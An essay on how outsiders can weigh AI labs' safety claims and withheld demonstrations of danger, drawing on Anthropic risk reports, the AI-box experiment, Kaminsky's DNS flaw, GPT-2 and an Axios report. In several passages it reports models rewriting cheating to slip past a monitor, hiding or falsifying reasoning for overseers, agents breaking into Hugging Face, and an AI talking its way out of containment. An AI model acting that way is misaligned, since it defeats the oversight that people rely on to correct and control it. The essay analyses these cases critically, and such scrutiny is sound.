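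Careful readers can contribute most at the last step, because they need only the text. For example, the report says that the argument from earlier models deserves less weight than before, because Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in ability than previous releases. A reader can ask which of the other steps has become strong enough to make up for this. Monitoring is one candidate, but it has limits. When Anthropic let Mythos Preview rewrite examples of cheating up to 50 times with feedback from the monitor, about 40% of the methods fell below the level that would count as a severe problem. Anthropic calls that setting unrealistically hard, since it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

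In the report, Anthropic also admits to problems that a company trying to look good would have been tempted to leave out. A technical error gave the scoring software access to the model's private reasoning in about 8% of training episodes, which could have taught the model to make that reasoning look better. Anthropic says its mistakes during development reflect a standard of care that would be insufficient for more capable models. These admissions are decent evidence that the report is honest, so they should raise trust in the company's account. But they should also lower trust in the model, because they are evidence that the process used to develop it was unreliable.

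A good redaction at least shows the reader which step it affects, as the footnotes in the April report do. The February report's contents list has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]", so a reader can't tell which part of the argument the appendix was meant to support.

Letting an outside reviewer read the missing text can reduce the problem. Anthropic showed METR an unredacted version of an earlier report on Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that it generally represented the evidence clearly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had less information when they reviewed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They read the internal version but based their review on that document alone. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no cuts. They could judge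 whether the conclusions followed from the evidence as Anthropic described it, but not whether the description was accurate.

Later measurements by other people can also test a step in a company's argument that readers couldn't check when it was published. The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. Much of the rest of the argument depends on this claim, because a lack of observed misbehaviour is reassuring only if the models couldn't have hidden it. AISI's December results make it harder to assume that the same claim holds for Mythos 5.2, though they don't refute the August claim, because they concern newer models. Readers can see this without access to anything Anthropic cut.

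Readers can also watch for changes in what a rating means. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for models that might help create new weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may give such groups significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may define the danger better, but a model that would have crossed the old threshold could stay below the new one.

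The same article says the August report redacts an incident, although Claude read the account of it when reviewing the report. Claude's opinion can't replace an outsider's, because Anthropic trained Claude and Claude is the subject of the assessment. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can now demand an outside review of these reports, but The Next Web found that it had not done so. The redacted incident would be a sensible place to start, because a reviewer could say whether it affects the low rating without describing what happened.

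## Secret demonstrations of danger

One bad run refutes a safety claim and also proves that the misbehaviour is possible. People who warn of a danger therefore need only one real example. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky offered two examples in which he had talked his way out of an imaginary prison, but he wouldn't tell anyone what he had said.

### What one instance proves

An argument from a demonstration of danger has two premises:

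1. The event happened as the claimant describes it.
2. The event resembles the feared one so closely that if it can happen, the feared one can too.

If both are true, the feared event is possible. This reasoning is equally valid whether or not the claimant publishes the details. Secrecy only makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether the premises are true. The probability that a demonstration proves its point is:

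P(both premises) = P(it happened) × P(it resembles the feared event, given that it happened)

Suppose an outsider thinks there is an 80% chance that the event happened and a 50% chance that, if it did, it proves the point (both numbers are invented). The demonstration then has a 40% chance of proving its point, and perfect evidence that the event happened would raise this only to 50%. The remaining 50% is the chance that the demonstration proves nothing, not the chance that the danger is unreal. In that case, the outsider would have to rely on other evidence.

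Failed attempts don't undo a real success, just as they don't undo a valid proof. But hidden failures matter a little here, because a few reported successes will be false. If 100 people attempt something impossible and each has a 2% chance of reporting success through dishonesty or misunderstanding, there is an 87% chance of at least one false report.

### The AI-box experiment

Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought they could keep a dangerously intelligent AI on an isolated computer, talk to it only by text and refuse to let it out. His mailing-list message *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes them as unable to imagine anything such an AI could say that would change their minds. He wanted to show that they were wrong by playing the AI himself. If a human could talk his way out, a much more intelligent machine presumably could too.

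*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024) summarises the game's official rules. The players talk by text for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper wins by refusing to release the AI for that long. He can resist in any way he likes, including by dropping out of character. Only a deliberate release counts, so the AI player can't win by tricking him into typing the words. The rules forbid real bribes and threats, and the players keep the conversation secret.

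Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July. He promised Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in, and both let him out. People later offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let him out. He played three more games, after checking that the gatekeepers could afford to lose the money, and won the first but lost the other two. He stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

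In total, he won three of five games. The two losses don't weaken the claim that a win is possible. They are also mild evidence that he wasn't fixing the results, since someone who could arrange a win would be unlikely to choose to lose the games with the most money at stake.

When Yudkowsky was asked for the transcripts in 2002, he said he didn't want people reading them and saying, "Oh, well, I wouldn't have been convinced by that." This is a fair reason not to publish, because a transcript would show what worked on one person, and a reader who felt immune to it might still give in to something else. Datawitch, who lost as gatekeeper, says the conversation would probably have been different if the players had expected strangers to read it.

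But neither reason rules out showing the transcript to one trustworthy person. A commenter on Datawitch's post suggested that such a person could read it and answer a few questions for the public, such as whether the AI player offered a bribe or whether the gatekeeper gave in to draw attention to AI risk. The answers would reveal almost nothing about the method. Without such a check, Yudkowsky's own label for his results, "anecdotal evidence", is about right.

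### What the critics doubted

The critics questioned both premises. In *About the AI-Box experiment* (2011), an anonymous writer argued that Yudkowsky had shown only that he could get someone to post a message announcing his release, which he might have done by threatening them in real life. A commenter replied that the rules forbid this. Another complained that everything depended on Yudkowsky's assurances, and a third pointed out that even a published transcript could be forged.

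These doubts are reasonable but shouldn't count for too much. Russell and McFadzean were named people who could have contradicted Yudkowsky, so a conspiracy would have had to include both of them. Yudkowsky could have made forgery harder by publishing a hash of each transcript on the day of the game.

The stronger objection is that the game doesn't resemble guarding a real AI, because the gatekeeper knows that no dangerous AI will escape if he gives in. The programmer Hal Finney raised a version of this objection within days of the second game. In Finney (2002), *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, he called the experiments fascinating but wondered how committed the gatekeepers really were, and what they had imagined would happen if they changed their minds. He proposed that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public before the game and suggest reasons for keeping the AI in, so that readers could see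 how firm the gatekeeper was before the secret conversation.

Finney's proposal is very good because it strengthens the weaker premise without revealing the secret. Yudkowsky called it "a very interesting point" and said he would suggest it next time.

Datawitch answers that the game is also much easier for the gatekeeper than guarding a real AI would be. The gatekeeper has to hold out for a couple of hours, whereas a real guard would have to do it full-time against something far more intelligent. That's true, but nobody knows whether these differences outweigh the lack of real stakes.

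Commenters on Datawitch's post offered to play as gatekeeper and bet $10,000 against $1,000 that they wouldn't give in. An AI player with more than a 1 in 11 chance of winning should expect to profit from accepting. A win at those stakes would also be better evidence than any of the early games, since the gatekeeper would have had a strong reason not to give in.

### Later players

In 2013, a player called Tuxedage reported in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* that he had won once as the AI and once as the gatekeeper. A reader who had seen the transcript of the AI win confirmed that the players had followed the rules. Tuxedage still thought that gatekeepers should normally win, and he knew of no AI player apart from Yudkowsky and himself who had clearly won.

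One reader, Alexei, found all this hard to believe and wrote that it wasn't very hard to say no. He agreed to pay $300 to play and another $750 if he lost. Before the game he gave Tuxedage a 2% chance of winning, while Tuxedage gave himself 90%. Alexei won, but he said afterwards that he had come close to losing a couple of times and was now a lot more confident that a good player could win as the AI. He then read the transcript of another of Tuxedage's losses, against an anonymous gatekeeper, and confirmed that it was genuine.

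Tuxedage later gave his record as three wins and three losses. This seems to include the game he won as gatekeeper, which would make his record as the AI two wins in five. Even that could overstate how often AI players win in general, because people who win easily as gatekeepers have little reason to write about it. One commenter on Datawitch's post had won easily as gatekeeper without writing about it, and wondered how many others had done the same.

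The games support Yudkowsky's claim less well than they support a narrower one, that some people who are certain they could refuse another person for two hours are wrong. Datawitch had thought losing was impossible. This is decent evidence that people overrate their own resistance, and it doesn't depend on how closely the game resembles a real escape.

The original question also matters less in practice now. As Datawitch points out, OpenAI and Google gave their chatbots access to the internet within months of launching them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped without having to persuade a guard. But laboratory staff still read what a model writes when they decide whether to release it, so overconfidence in their own judgement would still matter.

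### Kaminsky's DNS flaw

The American security researcher Dan Kaminsky also announced a danger and hid the details, but he settled the matter within a month. He had found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that computers use to turn a web address into the number of the machine that hosts the site. In an attack called cache poisoning, an attacker plants a false entry in a server's copy of the directory, which sends people who rely on that server to the attacker's site. Experts had known about these attacks for years but thought them difficult. Kaminsky said he had found an easy way to carry them out.

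McMillan (2008), in *Hackers gang up on Kaminsky over DNS*, reports that in late March Kaminsky brought together 16 makers of DNS software and persuaded them to release patches jointly, which they did on 8 July 2008. He then asked other researchers to leave the problem alone until August, when he would explain it at the Black Hat security conference.

Many of them were annoyed. Thomas Ptacek of Matasano Security thought Kaminsky was describing a weakness experts had known about since the 1990s. A DNS server recognises a genuine reply partly by a 16-bit identifying number, so a forger has only 65,536 possibilities to guess from. A blogger at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, suspected that somebody had published the flaw three years earlier.

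Kaminsky explained the flaw to Ptacek by telephone, and Ptacek withdrew his criticism the same day, saying, "He has the goods." Paul Vixie, whose organisation makes the most widely used DNS server software, had also received a detailed briefing and said this problem was different from the older one.

An outsider who trusted none of these people could still judge the claim by the repairs. David Dagon, a researcher at Georgia Tech who had seen the details, argued that the world's DNS vendors would not have patched and announced together "for no reason". Their coordinated patching is strong evidence, much harder to dismiss than a gatekeeper's word, because the vendors had examined the secret and then spent their own money on a fix. They were also competitors, and most of them had little to gain from making Kaminsky famous.

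The secret didn't last until the conference. Claburn (2008), in *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat*, reports that another researcher, Pieter de Boer, found the flaw 51 hours after the announcement. He kept quiet, but on 21 July Halvar Flake published a guess about how the attack worked. Matasano knew the answer from Kaminsky and, according to eWeek, confirmed the guess on its blog. Ptacek apologised late that day and the company took the post down, but people could still find a copy through Google. CircleID notes that Kaminsky got 13 of the 30 days of secrecy he had planned.

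When Kaminsky gave his talk on 6 August, nobody could seriously doubt the danger, because in late July someone had altered an AT&T server so that people looking for Google got a page of advertisements. The delay had also been useful, since the share of vulnerable servers among those tested through his website fell from 85% on 8 and 9 July to just over half by 25 July.

The case does show two drawbacks of this kind of secrecy. A private reviewer can leak, as Matasano did. Announcing that a danger exists also gives others a clue, since de Boer needed only two days to find the flaw once he knew there was one. In *Black Ops 2008*, Kaminsky (2008) concedes that withholding the details doesn't stop others from working out a flaw.

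His reason for secrecy was better than Yudkowsky's in one respect, since it expired once people had repaired their servers. Yudkowsky's reason would justify hiding his transcripts forever, because a reader could say "I wouldn't have been convinced" just as easily today as in 2002.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was a forecast, so OpenAI could not cite a real instance of misuse. It worried that people would use GPT-2, a language model trained to continue a piece of text, to produce spam or fake news. In February 2019 it released a small version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) and withheld the largest, which had about 1.5 billion.

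*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, describes the plan as staged release, in which the company put out successively larger versions and left time between them to study the risks and benefits. In August, when it released a model about half the size of the largest, OpenAI said it expected to release the full model within a few months unless its research partners' findings or misuse of the current model changed its mind. It released the full model in November.

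Staged release gave outsiders something to test at each step, so they didn't have to take OpenAI's word that the model could write. They could measure how much the text improved from one size to the next and guess how good the largest version would be.

The danger was much harder to assess. With the November release, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This could mean that there was little to fear, or that the staged release had worked. The finding also mostly covered the smaller models, since the public didn't have the largest one yet. OpenAI admitted that it couldn't know about every threat and that determined people could build a similar model.

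Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intentions but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the release as practice, arguing that if the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, somebody had to create them.

Etzioni was probably right about GPT-2, which looks weak compared with the models that companies have released since. But OpenAI said in November 2019 that misuse would become more likely as models grew more reliable and coherent, so its decision to release GPT-2 was not a prediction that later models would be harmless. GPT-2 is only one case in which a laboratory's fears went beyond the evidence, so it gives us little reason to think that later warnings are false alarms too.

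### The box at the White House

In April 2023 the biochemist Rocco Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a small black box into a briefing for White House officials. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if someone had assembled them correctly, and that a chatbot had provided the recipe.

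Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, had helped prepare the demonstration. According to Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help and got accurate instructions. He packed the unassembled materials, and a colleague took them to the meeting.

The demonstrators have never had to defend their secrecy very hard, because almost any detail of the conversation could help a murderer. That reason applies to the output as well as the method, unlike the reason for secrecy in the AI-box games. The first premise also looks well supported. Both men are named, the officials saw the box, and a chatbot trained on a large part of the internet could unsurprisingly repeat some biology. The judgement that its instructions were accurate rests mainly on Esvelt, but he was well qualified to make it.

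The resemblance is weaker. The fear is that someone without Esvelt's training could use a chatbot to make something they couldn't otherwise make. Esvelt knew what to ask and would have recognised a wrong answer. Nobody assembled anything, so the demonstration couldn't show whether a beginner could do the practical work. It also didn't show how much the chatbot added to what was available in a library.

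The test tubes didn't help with any of this. They proved that a scientist could obtain some materials, which is worrying but has more to do with the suppliers than with the chatbot. Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*, a podcast about the briefing, calls it a "stunt" but also says it alerted officials to the danger, and both descriptions seem fair.

A comparison would show much better whether a chatbot makes a difference to beginners. Researchers could give harmless laboratory tasks to two groups of beginners, only one of which had a chatbot, and publish how often each group succeeded. Outsiders could learn from the results even if the tasks and conversations stayed secret.

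### What the laboratories' staff told Axios

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios in November 2026 that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said the models were difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

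The claim that the laboratories had much stronger models than the public was easy to accept, since unreleased models had produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and attacked Hugging Face. The claim that many employees were frightened is also fairly credible, although "many" is vague and the two companies employ thousands of people.

There is much less evidence for the claim that nobody can control the models. Axios didn't describe a particular test, so outsiders have no specific event to check or compare with others. Two dozen sources are also weaker evidence than they sound, because they may all have heard about the same few tests from the same colleagues. As with a company's repeated demonstrations, their likelihood ratios can't simply be multiplied.

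The sources had an obvious reason to stay anonymous, so withholding their names shouldn't count heavily against them. Axios presumably knows who they are and can confirm that they exist, but it can't vouch for the tests because it hasn't seen them.

In the replies Axios quoted, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied the fears. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. A company would normally be quick to deny that it can't control its own product, so the lack of a denial is some evidence for the report. The evidence is weaker because a warning isn't always bad for business.

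### Warnings that are also advertisements

Warning that a model is dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Daniel Stenberg made this point about Claude Mythos Preview when he called the hype around it marketing. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic has been building a safety narrative that "reinforces its market position".

How strongly a warning counts as evidence of danger depends on the laboratory's commercial incentives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider gives a model a 30% chance of being dangerous, and that a laboratory with a dangerous model would warn the public 80% of the time. If warnings put customers off, a laboratory with a harmless model might issue one only 20% of the time. A warning is then 4 times as likely if the model is dangerous, and it raises the probability of danger to 63%. If warnings attract investors, and a laboratory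 with a harmless model would issue one 60% of the time, a warning is only 1.3 times as likely if the model is dangerous, and it raises the probability to 36%.

So a double motive weakens a warning but doesn't make it evidence of safety. Kaminsky was right about the flaw, and he had a double motive too. Ptacek (2008) complained in *Re: Speculation* on 19 July 2008, well after accepting that the flaw was real, that Kaminsky had received "a massive wave of press" just before his conference talk, and he was right about the publicity.

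The kind of danger a warning describes also matters. Warning that criminals could do terrible things with a model is good advertising, because it suggests that honest customers could do impressive things with it. Warning that the model deceives its developers and that they can't reliably stop it is much worse advertising, since few businesses want to buy such a product. The Axios sources mostly made the second kind of claim, and did so against their employers' wishes, or at least anonymously. That's a reason to take them more seriously than a press release, even though they offered less detail.

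### Anthropic's six-week delay

Claims are easy to make, so it seems sensible to look for actions that require the claimant to give something up. On 30 November 2026, six days after the Axios report, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents this and other measures as "a demonstration of our belief" in the rules he wants governments to adopt.

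Anthropic is delaying pretraining of its next frontier Claude model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees towards work such as alignment, and that its current products are unaffected.

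A costly action is informative only if someone who didn't believe the warning would refuse to take it. Let C be the cost of the delay, A the value of the good publicity and S the value that a sincere company places on the extra safety. A sincere company will delay if A + S is greater than C. A cynical one, for which S is zero, will delay if A is greater than C. The delay therefore tells them apart only when:

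A < C < A + S

Publicity was probably very valuable to Anthropic at that moment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that the company had made its stock-market debut on 19 November, after raising $81 billion in the largest public offering on record. Governments were also considering how to regulate the company.

The downside is harder to estimate. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he writes for, calculated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The postponement is short because the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

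Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because they are measuring different things. Anthropic could lose sales if starting six weeks late means launching a product after a rival, even if the delay hardly slows research. Such a delay would do little for safety but would still be fair evidence of sincerity.

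Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI research. This measure got less attention, but it impressed the forecasters more. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept this up, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

Outsiders also can't check that the delay is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly. That is reasonable, and it applies even more to the reassignment of 100 people, who all know whether they have new jobs. METR's staff inside Anthropic could settle the question by confirming that the company had planned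 to start in November.

Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, so even if it is real and expensive, it suggests only that Anthropic's leaders think their security and alignment methods aren't yet good enough for the next model. It doesn't show that the Axios sources are right about existing models. Earlier pauses were more closely connected to particular dangers. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in July, and that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks. But by then both companies had reputations to repair, which raises A as well.

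### What a withheld demonstration can still offer

Someone who has really seen something dangerous may be unable to publish it, but can still do much to make the report believable. The table compares the five cases.

| Case | Named witnesses | Rules fixed in advance | Critic who saw the details | Date for disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-box games of 2002 | Both gatekeepers | Full protocol came after the games | None | None |
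| Kaminsky's flaw | Vixie, Dagon and others | Not needed for a software flaw | Ptacek | 6 August 2008 |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI's research partners | A staged plan, open to change | Anyone, for the smaller models | "A few months" |
| White House briefing | The demonstrators themselves | None reported | None reported | None |
| Axios report | None | None reported | None reported | None |

Named witnesses are useful because they can lose something by lying and other people can question them. Their testimony mostly supports the premise that the event happened.

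Rules fixed in advance, such as a pass mark and a number of attempts, help with both premises. Finney's public interview with the gatekeeper would especially help with resemblance, since outsiders could object before they know the result that a test is too easy. If the rules themselves are sensitive, the claimant can publish a hash of them and show them to a reviewer.

If possible, the reviewer should be someone who has already said that the claim is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a friendly expert would vouch for a genuine demonstration 95% of the time and a false one 50% of the time. His support has a likelihood ratio of 1.9 and raises a 30% probability to 45%. A stubborn public critic might be convinced by a genuine demonstration only 80% of the time, but if a false one would convince him only 2% of the time, the ratio is 40 and the probability rises from 30% to 94%. Convincing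 Ptacek, a critic, in one telephone call therefore helped Kaminsky more than support from friends could have.

A disclosure date lets everyone know how long to be patient. It works best when the danger can be fixed, as the DNS flaw could. Instructions for making a pathogen may never be safe to publish, but the people who hold them can still set a date for releasing the harmless parts of their evidence, such as how often beginners succeeded with and without a chatbot.

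The laboratories could do most of this for the models that worry their staff. They could write down what would count as losing control of a model, run the test in front of an outside critic, and let the critic publish the result without the method. OpenAI would first have to lift its ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models.
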